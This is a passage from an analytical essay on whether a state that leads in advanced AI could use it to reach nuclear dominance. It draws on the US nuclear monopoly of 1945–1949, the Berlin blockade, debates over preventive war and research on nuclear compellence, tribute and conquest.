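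The North Korean case is strong evidence that a richer state can't always make a poorer one obey, but weaker evidence that nuclear weapons are the reason. North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and nobody had invaded it in the half-century between the Korean War and that test. It could already have killed huge numbers of people in Seoul with conventional weapons, and it had a defence treaty with China. American pressure also failed to stop the nuclear programme while North Korea still had no bomb to deter anyone.

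Russia is a second example, and a much larger power. Winter-Levy puts the American economy at about 15 times the size of Russia's and considers American conventional forces far superior, but says Russia can still limit American influence by threatening steps that raise the risk of nuclear war.

Survival is also a low standard for a great power. North Korea has kept its government and territory, but it is poor, isolated and unable to shape events in most of the world. If China or the United States ended up in that position, its rival would have achieved most of what people usually mean by dominance.

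### Where nuclear deterrence stops

A nuclear threat is credible when a government might prefer the risk of nuclear war to giving in. That is plausible when an enemy is about to overthrow it, but much less so when the dispute is over a distant island or another country's border. Goldstein and Salib point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the stakes for Americans were too low to justify risking a Russian nuclear strike.

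Nuclear powers also generally keep nuclear threats out of proxy wars, in which they support opposing sides, so the side with better conventional forces can usually expect to win. Goldstein and Salib think a state with AGI might therefore start many more of these wars. This need not make all-out nuclear war much more likely if the state avoided invading nuclear-armed countries. Strategists call a similar problem the stability-instability paradox, in which two sides that are confident neither will start a nuclear war may feel freer to fight smaller wars. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* lists the paradox among the Cold War ideas still worth studying.

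Better technology would not guarantee victory in these wars. Winter-Levy notes that the United States lost in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite having far better technology than its enemies. Fearon guesses that AGI will help defenders more than attackers once several states have it, because attacking troops have to cross open ground where drones and sensors can find them. Drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, but they also helped Ukraine hold back Russia. The leader would have its best chance before its opponents had similar weapons.

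A rival that kept losing proxy wars could send its own troops to a threatened country or station nuclear weapons there, as Russia says it has done in Belarus. This might deter the leader, but the rival could do it in only a few countries before its promises to defend them became hard to believe.

Goldstein and Salib's forecast that the loser of the AI race would keep its territory but lose its global reach follows from these limits. They doubt, for example, that if America fell behind, it could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

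### Taiwan

Taiwan is a harder case because both sides care about it a great deal. Beijing claims it as part of China. The United States sells it weapons but has no treaty obligation to defend it.

If China led in AI, it could use better targeting to destroy American ships, aircraft and bases in the western Pacific at the start of an invasion of Taiwan. Fearon notes that Chinese missiles already threaten these forces. Washington would then have to accept the loss of Taiwan or threaten nuclear war, and Beijing probably cares more about the island. The United States could reduce this danger by putting its conventional missiles on submarines, mobile launchers and bombers, as states do to protect their nuclear ones.

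If the United States led, it might sink a Chinese fleet invading Taiwan without attacking the Chinese mainland. China could still threaten nuclear war, but it would have to make the first nuclear move to rescue a failing invasion. Even then, nuclear weapons would not get its army across the strait. An American lead would probably make Taiwan safer, unless Washington used it to support formal independence, which would raise the stakes for Beijing.

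AI also makes Taiwan more valuable. Hendrycks and colleagues expect national power to depend increasingly on AI chips, and Taiwan is central to producing them. The United States might therefore take greater risks to defend Taiwan than it would for most distant territory, at least until it could make enough chips at home.

### Allies under another state's protection

The United States has promised to defend Japan, South Korea and its NATO allies, with nuclear weapons if necessary. This promise, known as extended deterrence, is harder to believe than a threat to retaliate for an attack on the United States. In 1961 French president Charles de Gaulle asked John F. Kennedy whether the United States would trade New York for Paris. American troops abroad make the promise more credible, because an attacker would have to fight them and could not be sure that the war would stay conventional.

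If China could defeat those troops within days, deterrence would depend mostly on the nuclear promise. Japan would have to decide whether Washington would risk losing Los Angeles to defend Tokyo. If Japan thought it wouldn't, it could build its own nuclear weapons or come to terms with Beijing. Britain and France would be in a better position because they could threaten to retaliate for attacks on their own territory whatever Washington did.

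The leader might dominate without threatening anyone. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* considers whether countries without their own frontier AI could permanently lose nearly all their economic and political leverage. An American ally in this position might change sides to get access to the leader's AI, and the US nuclear guarantee would not stop it.

Nuclear deterrence therefore leaves much of the world open to domination. Nearly half of the world's people live in the nine nuclear-armed states, but the other 184 members of the United Nations have no nuclear weapons. The leader could gain great power over many of them while its rivals kept all their nuclear weapons.

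### Would enough wealth buy a disarming strike?

Fearon argues that even massive economic growth would not let a state take territory from a nuclear-armed rival. This argument holds only while the rival's weapons can survive an attack. A rich enough leader might eventually buy the sensors, drones and interceptors to disarm its rival, so growth could be a slower route to nuclear monopoly.

The cost of missile defence gives a rough idea of how much richer than a rival the leader would have to be. Based on Congressional Budget Office figures for interceptors in orbit, the leader would need about $17 billion worth of satellites for each extra missile the rival could launch simultaneously. If each missile costs the rival $100 million, the defence costs 170 times as much. Even a leader 100 times as rich would then fall behind if both sides spent the same share of their income.

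If AI made the satellites ten times cheaper and the rival's costs stayed the same, a leader 17 times as rich could keep up with the rival's new missiles. If the two economies started equal and the leader's grew 30 percent a year while the rival's grew 3 percent, the leader would be that far ahead in about 12 years. If the rival's missiles also became ten times cheaper, the leader would need about 22 years to get far enough ahead. It would still need to deal with the missiles its rival already had, and with torpedoes and smuggled bombs, which satellites cannot stop.

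A broad technological lead could also expose submarines. Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, the United States would have a century's worth of new knowledge, and the last of its twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines would not yet have gone on its first patrol. This is a thought experiment rather than a forecast, and it describes progress in research, not deployed sensors. But it shows how a leader could come close to a disarming capability without trying to build one.

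Money would be much less useful for finding out whether a rival had hidden weapons. The slow route would also give rivals a decade or two to adapt, copy the leader's technology or attack. Forethought sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader from outgrowing them, but a state that expected to lose its deterrent in ten years would have a strong reason to consider using force.

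The leader could benefit long before it could completely disarm any rival. In the auction example, it could match its rival's willingness to take risks by cutting its own losses in a nuclear war by 96 percent. Cutting losses that far would be much harder against Russia than against North Korea, because 4 percent of Russia's deployed warheads is still about 72, while for North Korea 4 percent is two or three. As it grew richer, the leader might therefore start making demands of North Korea that it would not dare to make of Russia.

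## What did the United States do with its nuclear monopoly of 1945–1949?

The United States is the only country to have held a nuclear monopoly, which lasted from the summer of 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The United States dropped two bombs on Japan, which surrendered within days, and has not used one in war since. It did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its monopoly, and Moscow gave it few of the concessions it wanted. This record is reassuring if American leaders could have exploited the monopoly and chose not to, but much less so if they were too weak to try.

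### Bombs, bombers and war plans

The American arsenal was tiny for most of this period. The table compares declassified figures from the Department of Energy (1993) with the higher figures in Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, part of a standard collection of historical statistics.

| Year | Weapons (Department of Energy) | Total yield in megatons | Weapons (Gartner) |
|---|---|---|---|
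| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |

By the official count, which is the lower one, the whole arsenal of 1947 had little more than half the explosive power of one 455-kiloton warhead, the kind Lieber and Press used in their North Korean simulation.

Fewer than 13 bombs were ready to use. In the spring of 1947 the stockpile probably held parts for seven bombs, none of them fully assembled, and assembling one took 39 men more than two days. Through 1948 only about 30 bombers could carry an atomic bomb. All of them were based in New Mexico and would have had to move to bases much closer to the Soviet Union before they could attack it.

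Few people knew how small the arsenal was. In a 1949 speech that appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010), Senator Brien McMahon asked whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. He said only the atomic energy commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew. This secrecy probably made the monopoly look more formidable than it was.

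American planners did not expect the bomb to win a war by itself. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile 2000) describes a series of plans that treated it as a more powerful version of the bombing of Germany and Japan. Under Pincher, drafted in 1946, bombers would strike Soviet industry from Britain, Egypt and India while the United States mobilized for a possible invasion. Broiler, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff approved in November 1947, kept the early atomic attack but assumed much smaller forces. In drafting Crankshaft, the 1948 plan, planners considered trying to break Soviet morale by killing civilians on a huge scale, but drew back because they did not know whether it would work.

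The Harmon Report, which a US military committee delivered in May 1949, concluded that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry but would not defeat the country, and might make its people more willing to fight. The Soviet Union had recently lost about 27 million people in the war against Germany without surrendering. A year before the report, the United States had fewer than 70 atomic bombs.

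### The Baruch Plan and Eastern Europe

In June 1946 the United States offered to give up its monopoly under a plan that the financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations. An international authority would control nuclear industry everywhere, and the United States would destroy its bombs once the controls were working. President Truman had chosen Baruch because conservative senators trusted him. According to the magazine American Scientist, Baruch's changes to an earlier draft made the plan easier for the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, to reject. Molotov called it an attempt to secure "a veiled monopoly for the United States in this field."

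Molotov had a point. *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, notes that only the United States knew from experience how to make a bomb. If the agreement had collapsed, the United States would probably have won the race to rearm. Stalin may also have feared how foreign inspectors would affect a closed society, and he had been running a bomb programme since 1943.

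Moscow's refusal is evidence that a nuclear monopoly does not automatically bring concessions. But we can infer little from it about whether a direct threat would have worked, because Washington never threatened to destroy a Soviet city if Stalin rejected the inspectors.

The United States did not use a nuclear threat to loosen Stalin's hold on Eastern Europe either. Between 1946 and 1949, communist governments consolidated power in Bulgaria, Albania, Poland, Romania, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and East Germany, despite American protests. Soviet troops had occupied most of these countries since the war, so Stalin only had to keep what he already held. To force him out, the United States would have had to threaten a new war over countries that mattered much more to him than to American voters.

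A writer in The Spectator argued in 1947 that the nuclear monopoly would keep order only if every other country believed its owner would use the bomb. An aggressive state might convince them, the writer said, but a peaceful one would have scruples about starting a war.

The monopoly gave Stalin a reason for caution, but he might not have invaded Western Europe even if the bomb had never existed. American planners thought the Soviet army could easily overrun much of the continent, but the Soviet Union was exhausted, and by 1947 Stalin had cut his army from 12 million soldiers to just over 3 million. American studies at the time expected him to avoid a major war for several years.

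### The Berlin blockade

In June 1948 the Soviet Union blocked the roads, railways and canals to West Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. Stalin wanted to stop the Western powers from creating a West German state, or else to push them out of the city. The official Pentagon historian Steven Rearden writes that the crisis nearly led to a military showdown.

The United States and Britain supplied West Berlin by air during the Soviet blockade. In July 1948 Truman also sent about 60 B-29 bombers to Britain. They were the same type that had bombed Hiroshima, and newspapers treated them as a nuclear threat, but none had the modifications needed to carry an atomic bomb. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949, and West Germany came into being that month.

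The American monopoly clearly did not deter Stalin from starting the Berlin blockade. It may have deterred him from shooting down the transport planes, the only way Soviet fighters could have stopped the airlift, because that risked a war in which only the United States had atomic bombs. The bombers do not seem to have compelled him to lift the blockade, although some American officials concluded that nuclear pressure had worked. The blockade lasted another ten months after the bombers arrived, and the simpler explanation for its end is that the airlift had proved able to feed the city through the winter while a Western counter-blockade was hurting East Germany.

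The airlift also made the American position more credible than a nuclear ultimatum would have, because Truman only had to keep the planes flying rather than threaten to destroy Moscow over a blocked road. Stalin then had to decide whether to fire the first shot.

### The case for using the monopoly

In *Nuclear monopoly*, the political scientist George Quester (2000) sets out the case for a preventive war between 1945 and 1949. The United States would have used a limited number of primitive bombs to avoid a later war in which both sides had hydrogen bombs.

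Whether a preventive war in 1948 would have reduced expected deaths depends on how much it would have lowered the chance of a later thermonuclear war. Suppose, for illustration, that the early war would have killed 10 million people and the later one 500 million. The early war would then have had to lower the chance of the later one by more than 2 percentage points. If the Soviet army had overrun Western Europe in response and the early war had killed 50 million, the required reduction would have been more than 10 points. No thermonuclear war has happened since, which is evidence against the view that one was inevitable, but it does not prove that the risk was ever as low as 2 percent.

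Any gain from a preventive war also had to last. In *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, a review of Quester's book, Kenneth Blackwell reports that Quester thinks such a war would have fallen well short of a permanent solution. The United States would have had to stop the Soviet Union and every other country from building a bomb afterward.

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell is the best-known advocate of using the monopoly, though scholars still argue about what he advocated. On 1 September 1945 he wrote to a friend that only an American war on Russia, followed by a world empire, could save the world, but he called this "a thing which I should not dream of advocating." In an article of 20 October 1945, he proposed a world confederation with a monopoly of force. If the Soviet Union refused to join after being given time to consider, he wrote, war would be justified, and "a casus belli would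 not be difficult to find."

Russell's proposal became more explicit after Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan. In a speech on 3 December 1947, he suggested that a Western alliance should tell Russia, "if you will not join us we shall go to war with you." He thought Russia would probably give in, but by the following spring he no longer expected it to. In a letter to Walter Marseille on 5 May 1948, he predicted that Soviet troops would overrun Western Europe and that its recovery would take centuries, then added, "Even at such a price, I think war would be worth while."

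According to that letter, professional strategists had told Russell that neither air power nor atomic bombs could stop the Soviet army from reaching the Channel, and that in a few years the West would be stronger and Russia would still have no bomb. This persuaded him that it might be better to wait.

In November 1948, answering a question after a talk at Westminster School in London, Bertrand Russell said that if Soviet aggression continued, the choices were war before Russia had the bomb, war afterwards, or submission. He clearly preferred the first. Newspapers reported this as a call to attack. Russell denied having made such a call in a letter to *The Times* of 29 November, saying that the democracies should be prepared to use force if necessary and should make this clear to Moscow.

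Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, distinguishes calling for war from threatening war in the expectation that the threat will succeed. Perkins thinks Russell's public position until 1947 was a threat of this kind, and that only his letter to Marseille endorsed a threat he expected to fail. The philosopher David Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, denies that Russell ever publicly advocated preventive war, because the threat was meant to avoid one. The philosopher Douglas Lackey thinks the distinction nearly disappears when the ultimatum demands that a country surrender its sovereignty.

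Russell later gave conflicting accounts of his position. In 1953 he called the story that he had supported preventive war a communist invention. In a 1959 interview he called it "entirely true", then explained that he had meant pressing Russia to accept the Baruch Plan, by war if necessary. The evidence favours Perkins and Blitz on the wording, because nearly all of Russell's public statements were conditional. But he also said in 1959 that you cannot threaten unless you are prepared to have your bluff called, so a government that followed his advice would have had to be ready to fight in 1948 with about 50 bombs.

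**John von Neumann**, the mathematician who helped design the plutonium bomb, seems to have been more straightforward, and probably favoured preventive war during the monopoly. *Passing of a Great Mind* (Blair, 1957), an obituary in *Life* magazine, reports that soon after the war he urged the United States to build more powerful weapons and use them before the Soviets had their own. The usual evidence for his view is a remark quoted in the same obituary, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" But the obituary dates that remark to 1950, after the monopoly had ended, and does not say who heard it.

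Quester's list of advocates also includes Winston Churchill, several American generals and the physicist Leo Szilard. Szilard's place on it is doubtful. Gene Dannen, who has researched Szilard's life, flatly rejects the claim that Szilard supported a nuclear first strike.

### Why no preventive war came

The Pentagon study says that the United States never seriously contemplated preventive war during its monopoly. The study's author, whose name is blacked out in the public version, is probably Quester, so it is not independent support for his book. Gentile's evidence suggests that the study's claim is too strong. In December 1947 the board that had evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini Atoll recommended that the United States be ready to strike before an enemy could do it significant damage. The Joint Chiefs agreed that Truman should consider this and marked the relevant passages for him.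 The proposal was mainly to forestall an attack that an enemy was already preparing, rather than to destroy the Soviet bomb programme. Truman did not adopt it, and later wrote, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace."

American military weakness would have been reason enough to reject preventive war for most of the period. The bombs could not defeat the Soviet Union quickly, and the Soviet army could occupy Western Europe while the United States was still assembling them. Moscow could therefore retaliate there even though it could not strike American cities.

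The United States also thought it had more time. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense* says that American experts had not expected a Soviet bomb until 1952 at the earliest, and probably later. A book review in War on the Rocks recounts that the first Soviet test came in August 1949 without any warning from American intelligence. Washington had also tried to buy up the world's uranium, in the false hope that Moscow would not find enough. These mistakes made waiting look sensible, because the arsenal was growing quickly and a president who expected the monopoly to last until at least 1952 had little reason to start a war with 50 bombs. By the time the United States had well over 100, the monopoly was almost over.

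Quester gives more weight to morality, arguing that a liberal democracy could not have started a war of mass destruction in cold blood. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Sam Winter-Levy similarly says that American leaders did not think the public would tolerate such an attack and did not want to be seen as the aggressor. The diplomat George Kennan had a more practical reason for patience. He thought the West could contain the Soviet Union without a war, because Soviet leaders believed communism was bound to win and so were in no hurry.

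Events after 1949 help distinguish between these explanations, because the shortage of bombs soon ended. By the middle of 1950 the United States had nearly 300 bombs and more than 260 aircraft able to deliver them, and by 1952 it had 841 bombs. Some officials then publicly called for preventive war. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said the country should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace." The air force removed General Orvil Anderson from his post for recommending an attack on the Soviet Union. Time's *Background For War* reported that ordinary Americans kept discussing the idea after Truman silenced his officials.

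The historian Marc Trachtenberg's *A "Wasting Asset"* (1989) shows that American strategists worried throughout 1949 to 1954 about their country's shrinking advantage, and that senior people took preventive war seriously. The government still rejected it. NSC-68, the secret policy paper of April 1950, warned that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant and that it would make a satisfactory international order hard to build afterwards. Moral objections therefore probably mattered, but their influence is hard to isolate even here, because by then the Soviet Union had a few bombs and could still invade Western Europe.

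### How much would be different with AI?

A state that used AI to disarm its rivals would not have Truman's shortage of weapons. The United States now has about 3,700 usable warheads, nearly 300 times as many as in 1947. A state leading in AI could also watch its rivals much more closely. American leaders let their monopoly end partly because they misjudged Soviet progress. The AI leader might know, or think it knew, that its rivals were six months from catching up, which would make waiting harder to justify.

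Western Europe might no longer serve as a hostage either. If AI gave the leading state much stronger conventional forces, it could protect its allies while it attacked. But Russia and China can destroy American cities with nuclear weapons, which Stalin could not do in 1947, so a president today would have more reason to refuse a war than Truman had when he turned one down.

The moral objection could weaken. The plans of the 1940s meant burning dozens of cities, whereas a president might see an attack that relied on sabotage and very small warheads as self-defence. However, more than 80 years without nuclear war have created a taboo that barely existed in 1945, and Blackwell notes that Quester expects it to strengthen the longer it lasts.

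If Quester is right that the United States held back because it was a liberal democracy, its restraint is poor evidence about what an authoritarian state would do. The Pentagon study raises the question of whether Stalin, or even Churchill, would have used a monopoly to stop anyone else from getting the bomb. One government's behaviour over four years cannot settle that question, or how a future American government would behave.

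The two monopolies would also begin differently. The United States gained its monopoly by inventing a weapon during the Second World War, and did not have to attack anyone to become the only nuclear power. A state that used AGI to become the only nuclear power would have to disarm eight others, by force or the threat of it. If it used force, its leaders would already have ordered the kind of attack that Truman refused to order. American restraint after 1945 is therefore some evidence that a government might choose not to create such a monopoly, but poor evidence that a government that had created one would be restrained afterwards.

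## Could a sole nuclear power extract tribute or annex territory?

Suppose the leader has disarmed its rivals, and nobody can retaliate against its cities. To collect the tribute that Goldstein and Salib imagine, it would have to frighten other governments into obeying, but it could annex territory by force even if they refused.

### What a threat needs

In 416 BC Athens told the small island of Melos to submit or face destruction. The Melians refused, so the Athenians besieged them, killed the men and enslaved the women and children. Athens got the island, but its threat had failed, because a compellent threat is meant to make the target comply without a fight.

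Compellence works only if the target believes that the state making the demand can hurt it, will do so if the target refuses, and will stop if the target complies. Thomas Schelling's example was the threat "One more step and I shoot", which works only if the other person thinks standing still is safe.

A sole nuclear power could hurt its targets, but they might not expect it to use nuclear weapons. *Standoffs* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2017) argues that nuclear threats are rarely credible when a state wants to take something. A nuclear attack could destroy the territory in dispute. It would also provoke sanctions, push other countries into alliances against the attacker and encourage them to build nuclear weapons. A state making demands rarely has enough at stake to accept those consequences.

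A state that led in AI could also use less drastic punishments than a nuclear strike, such as disabling a port with drones or cutting off a city's electricity. Other governments would be more likely to believe that it would do these things over unpaid tribute.

### Why the promise to stop is hard to believe

Strength alone has not made compellence reliable. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025) cites three counts, in which American threats succeeded 18, 29 and 31 percent of the time. Pauly thinks part of the reason is that states work hard to make their threats believable but neglect to assure targets that the coercion will stop if they comply.

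That promise would be especially hard for an unchecked power to make, because each concession makes the next demand easier. A country that gives up its air defences is less able to resist the next demand, and paying once shows that it is willing to pay.

Suppose a country has assets worth 100, and the leader demands 10 and promises to ask for nothing more. If the country thinks there is a 50 percent chance of another such demand after each payment, it should expect to lose about 20 in total if it complies. If it thinks the chance is 90 percent, it should expect to lose about 65. If it also thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the leader will respond to a refusal by taking everything, refusing would cost it 50 on average. It should therefore pay in the first case and refuse in the second, even though the leader's demand and threat are the same in both.

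The leader could also compel payment by removing all doubt about its threat. If refusing meant a certain loss of 100, the country should pay even if it expected to lose 65 by paying. Overwhelming power can therefore make up for a lack of trust, as long as complying still leaves the country with something.

*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) describes a 2018 experiment in which 1,028 Americans were asked to imagine a crisis where China demanded that the United States recognize its claim to islands administered by Japan. Some respondents read that China had military superiority in the region, and others that the United States did. Chinese superiority made people more likely to believe China's threat, but less likely to believe that China would leave American forces alone if Washington gave in. The first effect was about twice as large, so Chinese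 superiority made people less willing to resist overall.

These respondents were members of the public thinking about small islands that do not belong to their country. They also had some doubt about China's threat at first, so greater power could make it more credible. Cebul and colleagues note that when a threat is already credible, more power may add little to it while still weakening the promise to stop. A sole nuclear power's threats could easily be credible already.

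A reputation for restraint helps a state win concessions. In the same experiment, people were about 13 percent less willing to resist if they read that China had kept a similar bargain with Vietnam. Bismarck built such a reputation by taking no Austrian territory after defeating Austria in 1866. A state that had just disarmed eight others by force would start with a much worse reputation. Sechser (2018) finds in *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining* that states give in more readily when they do not expect further challenges, but a sole nuclear power would be unusually free to issue them.

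Some governments refuse demands even when they are likely to lose a war over them. In 1939 Stalin demanded territory from Finland, whose population was less than one-fortieth of the Soviet Union's. Finland fought, and in 1940 it gave up more land than Stalin had first asked for, but it kept its independence. *Goliath's Curse* argues that weak states sometimes refuse in order to protect their reputations, because giving in invites further demands. The stronger side could offset this by asking for less or offering something in return, but its strength makes it harder to judge how much it needs to offer.

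### What would a war be worth?

If threats fail, the leader has to decide whether to fight. Its expected gain from a war of conquest is roughly

*G* = *pC* − *W* − *O*

where *p* is its chance of winning, *C* is the value of what it would capture, *W* is the cost of the war and *O* is the cost of occupation. Suppose the target's assets are worth 100, the leader has a 95 percent chance of winning, and the war costs it 5. If it could capture everything and occupation cost nothing, it would gain 90 on average. If the target could retaliate with nuclear weapons and the war cost 500 instead, the leader would lose 405.

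Disarming the target therefore removes an enormous deterrent. But a conqueror never captures everything, because machinery burns, skilled people flee or work slowly, and foreign customers go elsewhere. If the leader captured only 20 of the 100 and had to commit a further 30 to occupation, it would lose 16 on average even without retaliation.

If the target can work out that conquest would lose the leader money, it has some reason to think the leader's threat is a bluff. But the leader might still attack to frighten other countries into paying, so the target couldn't be sure.

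### The record of nuclear threats

Sechser and Fuhrmann test nuclear coercion with a dataset of 210 compellent threats from 1918 to 2001. They count a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force. By this standard, nuclear-armed states succeeded 20 percent of the time and other states 32 percent. When the challenger had nuclear weapons and the target did not, threats worked 16 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for all other threats.

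Once Sechser and Fuhrmann control for conventional strength, the stakes and other factors, the difference in success rates between nuclear and non-nuclear challengers is no longer statistically significant. Their evidence suggests that nuclear weapons add little to a demand's chance of success, not that they reduce it.

Sechser and Fuhrmann find little sign that nuclear states fail more often because they make harder demands. Only 51 percent of nuclear states' demands concerned territory or leadership, compared with 72 percent of other states'. Nuclear states also failed with some demands that the target could easily have met, such as the American demand in 1979 that Iran release the embassy hostages.

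These categories are broad, though. If a strong state demands provinces, a weak one demands villages, and each succeeds a third of the time, their success rates are the same but the strong state gains far more. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15* also points out that ambitious states and states in dangerous regions are more likely to build nuclear weapons. Nuclear and non-nuclear states may therefore differ in ways the statistics don't measure.

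*Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig, 2013), however, finds that among 52 pairs of nuclear-armed opponents in crises, the state with the larger arsenal was more likely to win. Kroenig argues that this state can run a greater risk of nuclear war because it would suffer less in one. A later analysis of 52 pairs, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, finds that superior states were over ten times more likely than inferior ones to achieve their basic goals.

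Each side disputes the other's data. In a Duck of Minerva blog post, Kroenig points out that some results from the dataset of threats imply that military weakness helps a state coerce others, and concludes that the coding must be faulty. Sechser and Fuhrmann reply in their book that about 85 percent of the crises in the database Kroenig uses contain no coercive threat. That database records a 1964 hostage rescue in the Congo as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although the United States neither threatened the Soviet Union nor won a concession from it.

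Downes and Glaser (2024) object in *Compelling with the Bomb?* that both datasets consist mostly of disputes in which nobody made a nuclear threat. They find only ten nuclear compellent threats since 1945. Three plausibly worked: American threats to Japan in 1945 and over Cuba in 1962, and a Soviet threat to China in 1969. Ten cases are too few for precise statistics, but they show that nuclear compellence can succeed.

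### How much of this applies to a monopoly?

Kroenig's data cannot directly show the effect of a monopoly, because both states in every pair had nuclear weapons. If Kroenig's explanation is right, a monopoly should be a very large advantage, since the leader would face no nuclear damage. Downes and Glaser report that an earlier study by Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal included crises in which only one state had nuclear weapons, and found that this state was more likely to prevail. This does not necessarily contradict the 16 percent success rate in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data, because a state can prevail in a crisis by fighting, which Sechser and Fuhrmann do not count as successful coercion.

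Several American threats failed but were followed by military victory. Iraq ignored the demand to leave Kuwait in 1990 and Serbia defied demands over Kosovo, and both lost the wars that followed. A sole nuclear power whose threats failed as often as American ones could still gain a great deal by force.

In many of the one-sided cases, a rival nuclear power could have intervened. When the United States demanded in 1964 that North Vietnam stop supporting the Viet Cong, a nuclear attack could have drawn in the Soviet Union. If only one state had nuclear weapons, no other nuclear state could protect the target, so its threats would be more believable than most of those in the record.

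Lists of threats also leave out governments that give in before anyone threatens them. *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority* argues that a vastly weaker nuclear state will concede before a crisis begins, unless conceding would also endanger its existence. The crises that do occur are therefore those in which the weaker side is unusually determined. The same logic suggests that a sole nuclear power could get many favourable trade deals and United Nations votes without making a threat that a researcher could count.

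A sole nuclear power's ability to coerce might be greatest just after the disarming strike. Downes and Glaser argue that the nuclear balance matters most when a threat surprises the target, as it did Japan in 1945, because the target did not account for it when the conflict began. A government that had just lost its arsenal would be in a similar position. Japan is an imperfect test, however, because the Soviet Union entered the war against it in the same week as the atomic bombings. Ten years into a monopoly, any government that defied the nuclear power would have had plenty of time to consider the consequences, so a threat might be less likely to change its mind.

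The parts of the record that never depended on retaliation apply best here. Most demands would still be worth too little to justify destroying a city, and the target would still doubt that the sole nuclear power would stop making demands. These two problems affect disarmament, tribute and annexation differently.

### Keeping rivals disarmed

The leader's first demand would probably be that its rivals admit inspectors and account for every warhead its strike had missed. A threat of force would be quite believable because the leader's monopoly would depend on the outcome. The leader also would not need to capture anything, since it could bomb a suspected site from the air.

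A rival would still have good reason to hide its remaining warheads, because surrendering the last of them would remove its best protection against the next demand. Iraq and Libya illustrate the problem. During the inspections of the 1990s, the senior Iraqi official Tariq Aziz complained that Iraq could go from 20 to 70 percent compliance and still have no guarantee against attack. In 1998 Iraq defied American and British threats over weapons inspections, and the two countries bombed it. Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, gave up his nuclear programme in 2003 after seeking assurances that the United States would not press for his removal. In 2011 the United States joined the military intervention that helped overthrow him.

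Confessing can also make a government's position worse because, as Pauly notes, a concession may reveal information that invites new threats. A government that admits to one secret bunker also admits that it lied, and the leading state may conclude that there are more bunkers. Pauly suggests that the coercer share what it already knows, so that the target gives nothing away by confessing. A state with excellent AI surveillance could do this well by showing the government photographs of the bunker, but this would also reveal how the state had found it and help the government hide the next one.

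Pauly also suggests separating demands, so that a partial concession brings partial relief. For example, the leader could lift a blockade in return for access to reactors while still disputing the number of missing warheads. It would have to keep such bargains with eight resentful governments for decades, but this is still the most achievable of its three aims.

### Tribute

France's payments to Nazi Germany between 1940 and 1944 show that a modern country can pay enormous tribute. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* describes them as one of the largest international transfers on record, and calculates that they required a 16 percent cut in French consumption for twenty years. But Germany occupied much of the country and held more than a million French prisoners of war, so it did not rely on threats from a distance.

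Without an occupation, the leader would depend on foreign governments to tax their citizens on its behalf. Those governments might fall, and their successors might come to power by promising to stop paying. The leader would have to enforce payment mostly with punishments short of a nuclear strike, such as sabotage, blockades or seizing assets held abroad.

Tribute might also matter less to the leader than it first appears. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so a 1 percent levy on everyone else's output would bring in about 3 percent of its own. In the RAND model described earlier, AI agents could add 3.8 percentage points to annual growth. One year of that extra growth would be worth more to the United States than the levy, and the gain would recur each year without threats to its trading partners. A 10 percent levy would raise much more, but it would give every country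 a stronger reason to refuse and to start a secret bomb programme.

Tribute makes the promise to stop somewhat more believable, because a state that collects money every year, unlike one that plans to loot a country once, has an interest in keeping the payer prosperous. The leader would probably avoid calling it tribute, and could instead make other governments sell it minerals cheaply, buy its AI services or pay for its military bases. Foreign politicians could defend such arrangements at home more easily than an annual payment to avoid being attacked.

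### Does conquest pay?

If the leader annexed a country, it would no longer need that country's government to cooperate, but it would still have to get something of value from the population. Liberman's *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) examines Germany's occupations in both world wars, the Allied occupation of the Ruhr between them, the Japanese empire and Soviet control of Eastern Europe. Liberman concludes that ruthless invaders can exploit industrial societies by repressing opposition and forcing the defeated to collaborate.

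The political scientist Stephen Brooks argued in 1999 that conquest had become less profitable. Companies now spread production across many countries, so an invader may capture one stage of a supply chain and lose access to the others. Advanced industries also depend on skilled people and foreign investment, and both tend to leave a country under military rule. An invader that captured a software company today might get little more than its offices, whereas a coal mine captured in 1940 could still produce coal.

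Liberman and Brooks could both be right about different economies, since an oil exporter would be a better prize than a financial centre. In the earlier calculation, where the war cost 5 and occupation cost 30, the leader would have to capture at least 37 of the target's 100 to break even.

How hard a country is to occupy depends heavily on how much its people resist, as the United States found in Vietnam and Afghanistan. After the Taliban refused to hand over al-Qaeda's leaders in 2001, American forces and their Afghan allies drove the Taliban from power in about two months, but the Taliban retook the country twenty years later. In Vietnam, more than half a million American troops could not secure a lasting victory. Even with better weapons, the United States often could not tell who was helping the enemy, and it could not make the governments it supported popular.

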